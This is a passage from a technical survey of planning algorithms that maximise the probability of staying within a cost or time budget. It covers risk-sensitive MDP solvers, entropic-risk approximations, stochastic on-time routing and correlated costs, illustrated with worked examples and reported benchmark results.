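TVI-DP becomes slow when costs take many different values, because it considers every possible remaining budget. *Efficient algorithms for Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with limited budget* (Moreira, Delgado and colleagues, 2021) presents two faster algorithms that still find an optimal policy. Early versions of both appeared in *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Process with limited budget* (Moreira, Delgado and Barros, 2018).

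One is an improved TVI-DP that ignores states from which the agent can't reach the goal. It also stops early when a larger budget can no longer help. Let c be the highest cost of any action. If every state has the same probability of success with a budget of θ as with θ − c, then no budget above θ can raise any of these probabilities, because a single action uses at most c of the budget. The highest cost in the builder's job is 9, and her probabilities stop changing at a budget of 9, so the algorithm would stop at 18 even if she asked about budgets of up to a million.

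The planner can also skip remaining budgets that no combination of costs can produce. If every action costs 500 or 700 and the budget is 2,000, only ten totals are possible, including zero, so the planner needs ten budget levels instead of 2,001. This method also allows costs that are not whole numbers. The method helps much less when costs are varied, because their sums soon fill most of the range.

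The other algorithm, RS-SPUDD, is for problems in which yes-or-no variables describe each state. For each remaining budget, it stores the probabilities of success in an algebraic decision diagram, a compact graph that leaves out variables that make no difference. If a robot's chance of completing a delivery doesn't depend on whether a certain light is on, the planner can treat states that differ only in that light as one. It updates many states at once by multiplying and adding whole diagrams.

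Budgets complicate this because if an action costs 2 in some states and 5 in others, the planner needs the diagram for θ − 2 in the first set of states and the diagram for θ − 5 in the second. For each cost, RS-SPUDD uses an extra diagram to mark the states where that cost applies. It then combines the relevant parts into one diagram before calculating the probabilities.

Moreira and colleagues compared the algorithms on two standard problems, with a budget of 500. The table gives the largest version of each problem that an algorithm solved.

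| | Grid navigation | Network maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| TVI-DP | 16 × 16 | 7 computers |
| Improved TVI-DP | 128 × 128 | 7 computers |
| RS-SPUDD | 512 × 512 | 12 computers |

The largest grid that RS-SPUDD solved has 1,024 times as many cells as the largest that TVI-DP solved, and RS-SPUDD was up to 26 times as fast. The gain on the network was much smaller. If each computer is either working or not, 12 computers have 4,096 possible states, only 32 times as many as 7 computers have. The improvement therefore depends on how much of the problem the diagrams can merge, which a planner can't predict from the number of variables alone.

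### Searching only part of the problem

A planner can also save time by not examining every situation that could arise. *Revisiting Goal Probability Analysis in Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) studies heuristic search for policies that maximise the probability of reaching a goal, including within a cost budget. The remaining budget is part of each state, as in Hou and colleagues' model.

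The search can keep an upper and a lower bound on the probability of success from each state. These start at 1 and 0 if nothing is known about the state. The search explores the actions with the highest upper bounds and updates the bounds with the results. Suppose it reaches the halfway stage of the builder's job with 7 left and tries the sure option first. That option always succeeds, so the search doesn't need to examine the gamble. It can also stop exploring an action once that action's upper bound falls below another action's lower bound.

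Steinmetz and his co-authors also exclude states where too little budget remains to reach the goal. Their planner calculates a lower bound on the remaining cost as if it could choose the result of every action. The builder's cheapest way to finish from halfway is to gamble and pay 2, so if she has only 1 left, the planner can immediately set her probability of success to zero. Calculating the exact minimum cost would often take too long. LM-cut, the best method in their tests, instead adds up costs that no successful plan can avoid.

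They tested 1,089 problems, 900 of which had a cost budget. These included deliveries, planetary rovers and simulated attacks on computer networks. Each budget was between one and two times the smallest amount that gave any chance of success, and each algorithm had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. LRTDP, the heuristic search that did best, repeatedly simulates the policy that currently looks best and updates the states visited. The table shows how many of the 900 budgeted problems the planner solved exactly.

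| | Without excluding states | Excluding states that LM-cut rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 533 | 645 |
| LRTDP | 562 | 699 |

Excluding states from which the goal could not be reached within the remaining budget allowed value iteration to solve 112 more problems, while switching to LRTDP without excluding them added only 29. Most of the improvement therefore came from this simple check. It works best with tight budgets like those in the test, since a generous budget rules out few states. Steinmetz and colleagues found that increasing the budget often made it easier to find a good policy but harder to prove that no other policy was better.

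Many users don't need that proof. A planner who requires a 0.95 probability of success can stop once the lower bound for the start state reaches 0.95 or the upper bound falls below 0.95. A security tester might ask only whether an attacker with a limited budget can reach a customer database with probability above 0.01. Such questions are usually quick to settle unless the required probability is close to the highest achievable one.

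One of their algorithms kept only lower bounds and followed each line of action to its end before trying another. On problems that both it and LRTDP could solve, excluding the quickest, it took about two thirds as long as LRTDP on average to find an optimal policy. But it then usually had to explore everything else to prove that the policy was optimal. If a planner has little time, it can use the best policy found so far, and the gap between the bounds shows how much better another policy could be.

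This kind of search starts with upper bounds of 1, and loops of free actions can stop them from falling. An earlier method, FRET, finds these loops after each search, removes them and searches again. Steinmetz and his co-authors saved time by looking for loops only in the current policy, which increased the number of problems solved from 84 to 105 out of 164. Those problems had no budget. When there is a budget and no action is free, there are no loops, so a single search is enough.

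### Replacing the probability with an exponential penalty

Any exact method has to distinguish between different amounts of past spending, and in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of digits in the budget. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the probability with an exponential penalty. The paper uses rewards, but the same method applies to costs.

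It relies on the Chernoff bound. For any positive λ,

P(C ≥ b) ≤ E[e^(λ(C − b))].

This holds because the exponential is at least 1 when C is at least b, and is never negative. With whole-number costs, exceeding a budget of 8 means spending at least 9, so b is 9 for the builder. Past spending doesn't affect which action minimises an exponential penalty, so for each λ the planner can work backwards through the ordinary states. The entropic risk measure is the logarithm of the average exponential, divided by λ, so minimising it gives the same policy as minimising the average exponential.

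The planner then has to choose λ. Marthe and colleagues do this by finding the optimal policies for the whole range of λ. They prove that there are finitely many of these policies, because the best policy changes only at isolated values of λ. For the builder, always gambling is best when λ is below about 0.034, and always taking the sure option is best above that.

Their algorithm, DOLFIN, works backwards from the last step and looks for the values of λ at which the best action changes. If one action is clearly better than the others at some λ, it is also best at nearby values, and they prove how far the algorithm can skip ahead without missing a change. In an example with two actions, it evaluated 22 values of λ, while a grid of the same precision required 800.

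A planner can choose from the resulting policies by picking the one with the lowest Chernoff bound, or by calculating each policy's actual probability of overrunning and picking the one with the lowest. The two methods lead to different policies for the builder.

| Policy | Lowest Chernoff bound on overrun probability | Actual overrun probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure option | 0.50 | 0.5 |
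| Always gamble | 0.90 | 0.4 |
| Choose by remaining budget | 0.87 | 0.2 |

The sure option scores better under the bound because the exponential penalty weights a total of 13 much more heavily than a total of 9. Calculating the actual probabilities corrects this and shows that always gambling is the best policy on the list. The best policy overall isn't listed because it depends on past spending.

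Marthe and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the distribution of rewards, a planner that tries a fine enough grid of values of λ finds a policy whose Chernoff bound is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible. The policy's actual overrun probability is no higher than that bound, but the guarantee doesn't limit how far this probability is above the lowest achievable one. Even with ε equal to zero, the builder would get the sure option and overrun half the time, when she could have reduced this to a fifth.

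### What it costs to ignore past spending

Marthe and colleagues measured this loss in a simulated shop that holds up to 10 items and orders stock over 10 periods with random demand. The aim is to end with a profit above a target, which they set as a fraction of the highest achievable mean profit. The table gives the number of failures per million runs.

| Target ÷ highest mean profit | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
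|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise mean profit | 111 | 5,730 | 97,700 |
| Lowest Chernoff bound | 23 | 3,280 | 87,800 |
| Best policy on DOLFIN's list | 13 | 3,260 | 87,800 |
| Best policy that tracks past profit | 0.6 | 785 | 44,700 |

Compared with maximising mean profit, the best of DOLFIN's 20 policies prevents about nine tenths of avoidable failures at the lowest target, half at the middle target and only about a fifth at the highest. The method is therefore most useful when failure is already rare. A shop that misses its target one time in ten gains far more from tracking its profit than from a more cautious fixed rule.

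In some problems, a policy can ignore past results without performing worse. Marthe and colleagues also tested an agent that has to walk to a goal near a cliff and receives a reward only when it arrives or falls. DOLFIN's best policy was as good as the exact optimum, because the agent has no earlier gains or losses to take into account. Tracking past spending is also unnecessary if every action costs the same amount and the policy can depend on the number of steps taken, since the step count determines how much the agent has spent.

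The shop is small enough for the exact method, so a planner wouldn't need the approximation. The approximation is useful when costs vary so much that the table of remaining budgets becomes too large, but then the planner can't compute the optimum and so can't measure the loss. It can recover part of that loss by choosing again from the list after each step, according to the actual remaining budget. The builder would then take the sure option with 7 left and gamble with 4 left, which restores the full 0.8.

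DOLFIN assumes a fixed number of steps, but many budget problems end only when the agent reaches a goal. Su, Petrik and Grand-Clément (2025), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show that a policy with one action per state can minimise entropic risk even without a fixed number of steps, as long as the process is sure to end. This makes a similar approximation possible for such problems, although the average penalty can become infinite when λ is high. For the technician who keeps trying repairs, this happens once λ reaches about 0.35, even though she is certain to succeed eventually.

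### A budget that limits only the average

A planner can include the remaining budget in the state without limiting the probability of an overrun. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, a paper for the ICAPS 2026 planning conference, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) use the remaining budget to maximise reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit. Their agent learns from records of past decisions, such as ships' movements in the Singapore Strait, where learning by trial and error would be dangerous.

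At each step, the agent may take an action only if the lowest expected cost of finishing after it is within the remaining budget. If nothing is random, the agent can subtract each cost from the budget as it goes, but this rule can fail when outcomes are random. If the builder's first step costs 4, she has 4 left, but her options cost 4.8 and 5 on average, so the rule forbids both.

Brahmanage and Kumar's solution, soft budget tracking, carries forward the margin between the budget and the lowest expected cost instead of the actual money left. If we ignore the discounting in their model, the builder starts with a budget of 8 and a lowest expected cost of 7.3, so her margin is 0.7. After the first step her lowest expected cost is 4.8, and adding the margin gives a soft budget of 5.5, whether she has paid 1 or 4. In both cases she may then choose either option. Her average total stays below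 8, but she spends 9 if she pays 4 and then takes the sure option.

The method provably keeps the expected cost within the limit, although it may rule out some policies that would have met it. On 38 benchmark tasks in three groups, the average cost in each group was between 57 and 81 per cent of the limit. These figures don't show how often individual runs exceeded the limit.

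## Choosing a fixed plan or route in advance

If the builder has to order everything before work starts, she must choose between the sure option and the gamble without knowing what the first step will cost. Her best chance of staying within a budget of 8 then falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A traveller who buys every ticket before leaving home has the same problem.

A fixed plan involves fewer decisions than a policy, but the best fixed plan is often harder to find than the best policy. Niknami and Samaranayake note that a planner can compute the best routing policy in pseudo-polynomial time, but they knew of no polynomial-time method for finding the best fixed route when costs can follow any distribution.

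### Why shortest-path search fails

Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for finding shortest paths, works outwards from the start and keeps only the best route found so far to each place. This works for minimising expected cost, because finishing two routes in the same way adds the same amount to both averages, but it can miss the route most likely to stay within budget.

Suppose a driver has a budget of 10 and can cover the first leg of a journey in two ways. The table gives the probability of staying within budget for two possible costs of the remaining journey.

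| First leg | Mean cost | If the rest costs 5 | If the rest costs 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always costs 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Costs 3 with probability 0.6, otherwise 6 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The sure leg is better if the rest of the route costs 5, and the uncertain leg is better if the rest costs 7. No single score for the first leg can rank the two options correctly in both cases. The uncertain leg has the lower mean cost in either case, and the probability of having spent at most 10 after the first leg is 1 for both options.

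On a fixed route, the driver has to take the same next road whether the first leg cost 3 or 6, so the planner has to judge that road for both cases together. A policy avoids this difficulty because the driver chooses the next road at the junction, knowing the remaining budget. The planner therefore needs only one probability for each combination of place and remaining budget.

Timetables can cause the same problem even for expected travel time. In *Path Planning under Time-Dependent Uncertainty* (2013, first appeared in 1995), Wellman, Ford and Larson describe a trip from Ann Arbor to Montreal with a change to a train at Windsor. A bus always reaches Windsor at 13:30, while a taxi is equally likely to arrive at any time from 13:10 to 14:00. The bus arrives five minutes earlier on average, and is the better choice if the train leaves at 13:45, because the taxi would miss it 30 per cent of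 the time. If the train leaves at 13:25 and the next is hours later, the taxi is better, because it has a 30 per cent chance of catching the train and the bus has none.

### Normally distributed costs

The search is easier when the roads have independent, normally distributed costs, because a mean and a variance then describe each route's cost. The mean μ is the sum of the roads' means, and the variance σ² is the sum of their variances. Nikolova and colleagues look for the route with the highest (B − μ)/σ. This ratio is not a sum over roads, so Dijkstra's algorithm can't maximise it directly.

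Suppose a driver has four routes to work.

| Route | Mean (minutes) | Variance | On time within 54 | Within 58 | Within 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 50 | 100 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Ring road | 52 | 49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| High street | 54 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Canal road | 56 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

On a graph of variance (vertical) against mean (horizontal), good routes lie towards the lower left. No other route has both a lower mean and a lower variance than the high street, yet the high street is never the best choice for a budget of 50 or more, because it lies above the straight line between the ring road and the canal road. At a mean of 54, that line has a variance of 29.

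The reason is the shape of the objective. For a positive number γ, a route with a mean below the budget scores at most γ if

σ² ≥ ((B − μ)/γ)².

Let γ be the higher of the ring road's and canal road's scores. The points with scores of at most γ lie on or above a curve shaped like part of a parabola, so this region contains the straight line between any two of its points and everything above that line. The ring road and canal road are both in the region, and the high street lies on or above the line between them, so its score can't exceed γ.

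The best route must therefore lie at a corner, or extreme point, of the lower-left boundary. Every corner minimises μ + λσ² for some λ ≥ 0. The canal road, which has the lowest variance, does so once λ is large enough. Because this weighted sum adds up along a route, the planner can minimise it by giving each road a length equal to its mean plus λ times its variance and running Dijkstra's algorithm.

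To find all the corners, the planner starts with the route of lowest mean (the motorway) and the route of lowest variance (the canal road). It then picks the λ at which these two tie:

50 + 100λ = 56 + 9λ, so λ ≈ 0.066.

At this λ, the ring road has a lower sum than the motorway and the canal road, 55.2 against 56.6, so it is another corner. The planner repeats the step between the motorway and the ring road, and between the ring road and the canal road. Neither run finds a new corner, so five shortest-path runs have found all three. Comparing their scores shows that the motorway is best for budgets from 50 to about 56.7, the ring road from about 56.7 to 59, and the canal road above 59.

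In a large network, the number of corners determines the running time. Nikolova and colleagues use an earlier result to show that a network with n junctions has n^Θ(log n) corners in the worst case, meaning n raised to a power proportional to log n. This number grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. For 1,024 junctions, n^(log₂ n) is 2¹⁰⁰, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰²⁴.

Networks with very many corners seem to be unusual. If the lists of means and variances are random vectors, the expected number of corners is at most about nine times the number of roads. Nikolova and colleagues prove a similar bound for any network after small random changes to its means and variances. Neither model describes real traffic, but the results suggest that a network has very many corners only if its means and variances are finely tuned.

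The method requires a budget no lower than the lowest mean, which is 50 in the example. Below that, more variance raises a route's score, and the best route may not be at one of these corners. Finding the most variable route that never repeats a junction is strongly NP-hard, meaning it is hard even when all the numbers are small. If routes may repeat junctions, a pseudo-polynomial method can find the lowest mean for each possible total variance and then compare the scores.

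With some other distributions, the problem is as easy as minimising expected cost. Suppose the delays on different roads are independent and each follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events. A route's total delay is then also Poisson, with a distribution that depends only on its mean, so the route with the lowest mean is the most likely to be on time, whatever the deadline. For exponentially distributed delays, Nikolova and colleagues give an approximate method that allows slightly more time and a slightly higher chance of lateness than the user specified.

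### Keeping every undominated route

For general cost distributions, a search has to store the whole distribution for each partial route. It can discard a partial route only if another route to the same place dominates it, meaning that the other route is at least as likely to stay within budget, whatever the budget is. The search must keep both of the driver's possible first legs, because the uncertain leg is more likely to cost at most 3 and the sure leg is more likely to cost at most 5. It can discard a third leg that costs 5 or 6 with equal probability, because the sure leg dominates it.

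This is safe when the cost L of the partial route is independent of the cost R of the rest. The probability of staying within budget is then

P(L + R ≤ B) = Σ P(R = r) P(L ≤ B − r),

where the sum runs over the possible values r. Replacing the partial route with one that dominates it can't reduce any term, so it can't reduce the total.

Nie and Wu's 2009 search uses this rule. It keeps a list of undominated routes to each junction, extends them one road at a time and combines the cost distributions. The search is "label-correcting" because a better route can remove an entry, or label, that the search has already extended. Niknami and Samaranayake report that it takes about half a minute on networks of a few hundred to a thousand junctions, but performs poorly on the networks of large cities, which can have tens of thousands.

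Wellman and colleagues extend the rule to travel times that depend on the time of departure. They require only that leaving later never raises the probability of arriving by any given time. This holds for trains if they don't overtake one another, or if the traveller can wait for the faster one. They prove that discarding dominated routes is then safe for any deadline. They also show that any stricter rule for comparing two partial routes would sometimes discard the one with an arbitrarily better continuation.

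They tested the search on random square-grid bus networks. It ran out of memory on grids larger than 8 × 8 unless it discarded dominated routes, which let it handle grids up to 17 × 17, with about 600 million possible routes. But the number of undominated routes can still grow very quickly, and each comparison involves whole distributions. In *A Branch-Price-Cut-And-Switch Approach for Optimizing Team Formation and Routing* (2024), a study of airport baggage handling with random travel times, calculating the distributions of start times took up most of the time spent extending routes.

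Discarding a dominated partial route can be a mistake when costs are dependent. Suppose one route to a junction takes 10 minutes and another takes 11, so the first dominates the second at the junction. If drivers on the first route then have to wait to turn across the traffic, and the next road takes them 8 minutes instead of 5, the second route is better overall, at 16 minutes rather than 18.

*Efficient Stochastic Routing in Path-Centric Uncertain Road Networks* deals with this by storing joint distributions of travel times for stretches of road that many recorded trips followed. The method joins overlapping stretches into longer ones before any driver asks for a route. In its model, each longer stretch is independent of whatever the search adds to it, so the search can again discard dominated routes.

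### Searching large road networks

A search can also abandon a partial route that has little chance of arriving on time. *Computational Framework for Bézier Distributions* (2026) does this to find the shortest route that meets a time budget with a required probability. The search follows one route at a time and drops it if the probability of meeting the budget would be too low even with the best-case travel time for the rest of the trip. One test was a rush-hour trip across a city with a budget of about 38 minutes.

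Niknami and Samaranayake use a more accurate upper bound. They first compute the best policy, then give each partial route the score

Σ q(t) u(B − t),

where q(t) is the probability that the partial route takes time t, and u(θ) is the best policy's probability of finishing within θ from where the route ends. This score is the driver's chance of success if the route is fixed so far but open to revision from then on. No fixed continuation can do better.

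Suppose two roads lead on from the junction after the driver's first leg. The main road always costs 5, and the back road costs 4 or 8 with equal probability. With a budget of 10, the sure leg scores 1, because it leaves exactly enough for the main road. The uncertain leg scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, because the driver can take the main road with 7 left and the back road with 4 left. The search extends the sure leg first, finds that taking the main road keeps the route within budget with probability 1, and stops without extending the uncertain leg.

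The first complete route to reach the top of the search's list is always optimal, because each other entry's score is an upper bound on the probability that any route extending it stays within budget. In the worst case, the policy is a poor guide and the search considers exponentially many routes. In Niknami and Samaranayake's tests, however, computing the policy nearly always took longer than finding the route.

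In tests on road networks for San Francisco and Luxembourg, with time divided into seconds, preparing the network in advance made the method much faster. In one version, the planner records the smallest budget at which each road becomes part of a best policy to some place in a given region, and ignores the road for smaller budgets. In the other, it keeps only roads that belong to a best fixed route between the relevant regions.

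| | San Francisco | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|
| Junctions | 2,643 | 30,647 |
| Road links | 6,588 | 71,655 |
| Travel budget (seconds) | 1,600 | 3,500 |
| Query time with no preparation (seconds) | 5.23 | 9.95 |
| Keeping only roads that best policies use | 0.97 | 7.07 |
| Keeping only roads that best routes use | 0.08 | 0.12 |

For comparison, Nie and Wu's search took between 7 and 18 seconds on average for a network of 2,950 links and a budget of only 100 time steps. The fastest version of the new method needs far more preparation because it must find the best routes between all pairs of junctions, of which Luxembourg has almost a billion. Niknami and Samaranayake prepared regions only as they needed them, which still took 9,000 processor-hours. The San Francisco travel times came from real data, while those for Luxembourg were estimates based on speed limits.

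*Efficient Stochastic Routing in Path-Centric Uncertain Road Networks* uses similar upper bounds on a network for Aalborg with 32,226 junctions and 78,348 links. For peak hours, a simple bound based on straight-line distance took 2 hours to prepare and answered queries in 0.364 seconds on average. The method with the fastest queries took 37 hours to prepare and 0.067 seconds per query. It also answered queries in under a tenth of a second on a network for Xi'an with 236,733 links.

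In one Aalborg example with a 15-minute budget, the chosen route had a 72.1 per cent chance of being on time, compared with 66.7 per cent for the route from Google Maps. Both figures come from the model that chose the first route, so they don't show how often drivers would arrive on time.

### A fixed route or one revised on the way

If roadworks close the sure leg, the driver must start with the uncertain one. A fixed route that continues on the main road stays within a budget of 10 with probability 0.6, and one that continues on the back road does so with probability 0.5. A driver who chooses at the junction stays within budget with probability 0.8.

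Nikolova and colleagues suggest that a driver can adapt a fixed route by running their algorithm again with updated information. This would recover the 0.8 here, but only if the driver has already chosen the uncertain leg. Suppose a direct road has a 0.7 chance of staying within budget. A planner that compares fixed routes picks it over the route along the uncertain leg and the main road, so the driver never reaches the junction where revising would help. A planner that computes a policy would take the uncertain leg, because it accounts for the later choice from the start.

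Wellman and colleagues compared the approaches on a 10 × 10 bus network for deadlines from 150 to 250 minutes. The adaptive policy was always the most likely to arrive on time, followed by the best fixed route and then the route with the lowest expected time. All three nearly always missed deadlines near 150 minutes and usually met those above 230, so the choice between them mattered mainly for deadlines in between.

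*Stochastic Shortest Paths and Risk Measures* (Parmentier and Meunier, 2014) notes that a traveller who can revise the route along the way may visit the same place twice when following the best policy. Turning back can make sense after an unexpectedly slow road, even though an undominated fixed route never contains a loop.

The value of revising also depends on how well early delays predict later ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Graph-Indexed Trajectory Patterns for Stochastic On-Time Arrival Routing*, tested this on a small network where a driver crosses one road and then chooses between two others. When the first road was slow, one of the other two tended to be slow too. Using the first road's travel time to choose the next raised the on-time probability from 49.9 to 52.9 per cent. When the travel times were independent, the gain was only 0.03 percentage points, but the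 two onward roads then had the same distribution, so choosing between them could not help. In the roadworks example, revising adds 20 percentage points even though the costs are independent, because the best onward road depends on the remaining budget.

Wang and colleagues also trained a neural network to choose roads using the whole record of a journey so far. On a 76-link model of Sioux Falls with simulated, correlated travel times, its on-time probability was 2.8 to 3.3 percentage points higher than that of the best of six other methods. On a 914-link model of Anaheim, the advantage was 0.4 to 1.0 points. Removing the travel history from the Sioux Falls version lowered the average on-time probability by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, so the history accounted for only a small part of the advantage there.

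### Planning sequences of actions

Classical planning looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, given what each action requires and changes. Its basic form involves no randomness. Little work in this field directly maximises the probability of staying within budget. One exception is the HTN planners that Alnazer and colleagues criticise for ignoring the size of an overrun. Other planners that deal with budgets or uncertain quantities usually solve a related problem.

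Marinescu and Coles (2016), in *Heuristic Guidance for Forward-Chaining Planning with Numeric Uncertainty*, require a plan to succeed with at least a chosen confidence θ. Their planner searches forwards from the initial state, adding one action at a time and tracking the distribution of quantities such as battery charge. Suppose a rover needs at least 8 units of power to move and has a normally distributed charge with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. It has enough with probability 0.84. For a confidence of 0.99, the mean charge would have to be at least

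8 + 2 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 12.7,

so the rover has to recharge first.

The planner decides which partial plans to extend by estimating how many more actions each one needs. An earlier version set every quantity to its median value for this estimate, so it would treat the rover as able to move at once. The newer version includes the safety margin and accounts for actions that reduce uncertainty, such as recharging a battery to a known level or weighing a lorry's load. It uses the smallest variance that the available actions could achieve, to avoid rejecting a workable plan.

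Marinescu and Coles tested both versions on problems involving planetary rovers, lorries buying bulk goods, and an underwater vehicle with uncertain action times and a strict limit on total time. At θ = 0.99, the new estimate generally reduced the search greatly, and they could solve some rover problems with it that they could not solve with the old one. The improvement was smaller at θ = 0.8, and there was none at θ = 0.6, where the safety margin is small.

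A user could look for the most reliable plan by raising θ until the planner fails to find one. But the planner may run out of time even when a plan exists, so this would give a good plan without proving that it is the most reliable.

In orienteering problems, the aim is to collect as much reward as possible by visiting places on the way to a destination, with a limited travel budget. *N(CO)²* (2026) describes a method that builds a path one place at a time, using random samples of the travel costs. It adds a place only if going there and then straight to the destination would exceed the budget in no more than a permitted fraction of the samples. *Solving Stochastic Orienteering Problems with Chance Constraints Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) instead describes a method that searches again after each move, using the time the move actually took. Both methods seek reward while limiting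 the probability of going over budget, so neither looks for the path most likely to stay within it.

The name "bounded-cost search" can also be misleading. *Potential Search* looks for any plan that costs no more than a fixed budget, and first extends the partial plans most likely to lead to one. The action costs are certain, so the probability reflects only the planner's uncertainty about the cost of completing a partial plan.

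Steinmetz and colleagues address the probability of staying within budget, but their algorithms compute policies rather than fixed plans. In 2016 they described optimal algorithms for maximising goal probability as "severely underexplored". Dominance search is a natural starting point for fixed plans, because a planner can compare two action sequences that reach the same state just as it compares two routes to the same junction. Wellman and colleagues had already tried this on a sliding-tile puzzle with uncertain move costs, but they left the results for a later paper. In larger problems, the number of states could also make it impractical to compute a policy to guide the search.

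### Dijkstra's algorithm inside a planner

Dijkstra's algorithm can still be useful when movements are uncertain, if the objective is to minimise expected cost. In *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation*, Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026) use it to guide a robot that sometimes slips sideways. Their method, DORA, produces a policy that specifies what the robot should do wherever it slips.

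DORA runs Dijkstra's algorithm on a map where every move succeeds, but adjusts the cost of each move to allow for slips. Suppose a move costs 1 and should take the robot to a cell from which the expected remaining cost is 10. With probability 0.1, it slips to a cell from which that cost is 30. The adjusted cost is

1 + (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30) − 10 = 3.

Arief and colleagues prove that if these adjusted costs are correct and none is negative, one run of Dijkstra's algorithm gives an optimal policy. The remaining costs are unknown at first, so the planner starts with estimates and updates them after each run. It does three runs before each trip and learns the move costs from experience.

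In a simulated warehouse with 266 states, DORA's total excess cost over 800 trips matched that of value iteration using the true transition probabilities, and DORA needed about one-eleventh of the computation. Without the adjustment for slips, the excess cost was 24 times as high. In a separate test with no collision zone, all the adjusted costs were non-negative for slip probabilities up to 0.3. In a drone problem, some adjusted costs were negative because of another agent's movements, and setting those to zero gave a policy 5.8 per cent worse than the best. DORA's own estimates still led to a policy within 1 per cent of the best.

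DORA can also limit the probability of a collision, but not the probability of exceeding a cost budget. If the collision risks at each step are independent, the probability of avoiding a collision is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one at each step. Giving each step with collision probability p a weight of −log(1 − p) turns this product into a sum, which Dijkstra's algorithm can minimise. The probability of staying within a cost budget can't be turned into a sum this way, because whether a step causes an overrun depends on what the other steps cost.

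When the permitted collision rate fell from 0.30 to 0.02, the average rate fell from 0.268 to 0.011 and the expected cost rose from 22.4 to 34.0. The limit applied to the average over many trips, and some individual test runs exceeded it at intermediate limits.

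## Where the budget and the cost distributions come from

A planner who minimises expected cost needs only the mean cost of each action, but one who maximises the probability of staying within budget also needs to know the budget, how widely each cost varies, and whether costs tend to rise together. A mistake about any of these can make a plan look much safer than it is.

### Costs that rise together

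If a plan has ten actions, each with a normally distributed cost of mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the expected total cost is 10 regardless of how the costs are related. If every pair of costs has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 10 × 0.25 × (1 + 9ρ), so it increases with ρ. The table assumes that the total is also normally distributed.

| Correlation between any two costs | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
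|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the total | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Probability of staying within 12 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Budget needed for probability 0.95 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 18.2 |

A correlation of only 0.1 between the costs raises the probability of an overrun from 10 to 18 per cent. When the budget is below the mean cost, correlation makes an overrun less likely. With a budget of 8, the plan has a 10 per cent chance of staying within budget if the costs are independent and a 34 per cent chance if they move together.

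Kim and Jang prove that the stages' separate cost distributions are not enough to determine the overrun probability. In their example, each of ten stages costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The total exceeds 9 with probability 1/2 if a single coin toss determines all ten costs, but with probability 1/1,024 if each stage has its own toss.

Delays on neighbouring roads usually rise together because the roads share weather, accidents and rush hours, but many route planners treat the delays as independent. *A New Formulation of The Shortest Path Problem with On-Time Arrival Reliability* (2018) attributes inaccurate travel times over whole routes to this assumption. Sokolov and Soyer (2026), in *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability*, measured the error with data from 16 sensors along 8.26 miles of the I-55 motorway in Chicago. Methods that assumed independence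 produced ranges that should have contained the actual travel time 90 per cent of the time, but did so only 34 to 37 per cent of the time.

Sokolov and Soyer's own model adds one hidden variable, which changes over time, for traffic conditions on the whole road. Once that variable is fixed, the sections of road are independent, so the calculation is as quick as before. The model's ranges contained the actual travel time in 95.4 per cent of cases, so they were slightly too wide. A single shared variable suits one stretch of motorway but may work less well for a trip across a city, where a blockage on one road can empty the next.

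When costs are dependent, the remaining budget also no longer captures everything useful about the past. Flajolet, Blandin and Jaillet (2014), in *Robust Adaptive Routing Under Uncertainty*, let the cost of each road depend on the last m costs and include those costs in the state. Computing time then grows exponentially with m, but the driver can use early delays to predict later ones. Doing so gained the driver three percentage points in Wang and colleagues' small network. When they shuffled the records so that the first road's time came from a different trip, the gain almost disappeared.

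### What the mean and variance guarantee

A planner may have good estimates of a plan's mean and variance but no idea of the shape of its cost distribution. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, still gives a guarantee. For any budget above the mean,

P(C ≤ B) ≥ (B − μ)² / (σ² + (B − μ)²).

Plan A has a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so with a budget of 11 its probability of staying within budget is at least 1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.8.

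| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed probability of staying within 11 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The same probability if costs are normal | 0.977 | 0.691 |
| Budget that guarantees probability 0.95 | 12.2 | 26.4 |
| Budget needed for 0.95 if costs are normal | 10.8 | 15.6 |

No better guarantee is possible from the mean and variance alone. A plan that costs 9.75 with probability 0.8 and slightly more than 11 otherwise has almost the same mean and standard deviation as plan A, and it goes over budget a fifth of the time.

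With z = (B − μ)/σ, the guarantee equals z²/(1 + z²), which rises with z. For budgets above the mean, the plan with the best guarantee is therefore also the plan most likely to stay within budget if costs are normally distributed, but under other distributions a different plan may be more likely to do so. If plan A has the two-value distribution just described, its probability of staying within budget is 0.80, while a plan with a normally distributed cost of mean 10 and standard deviation 1 has a probability of 0.84, although its guarantee is only 0.5. For budgets at or below the mean, the inequality gives no guarantee.

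The variance of the total still depends on the correlations. If the planner with ten actions knows nothing about them, it has to allow for costs that all rise together, and the guaranteed probability of staying within a budget of 12 is only 0.14. If it knows that the costs are uncorrelated, that probability is 0.62. *Service Time Window Design in Last-Mile Delivery* (2025) describes an approach between these two, in which the delivery company estimates the means and correlations from its records. It then chooses the time windows it offers customers based on the worst earliness and lateness that any distribution with those values could produce.

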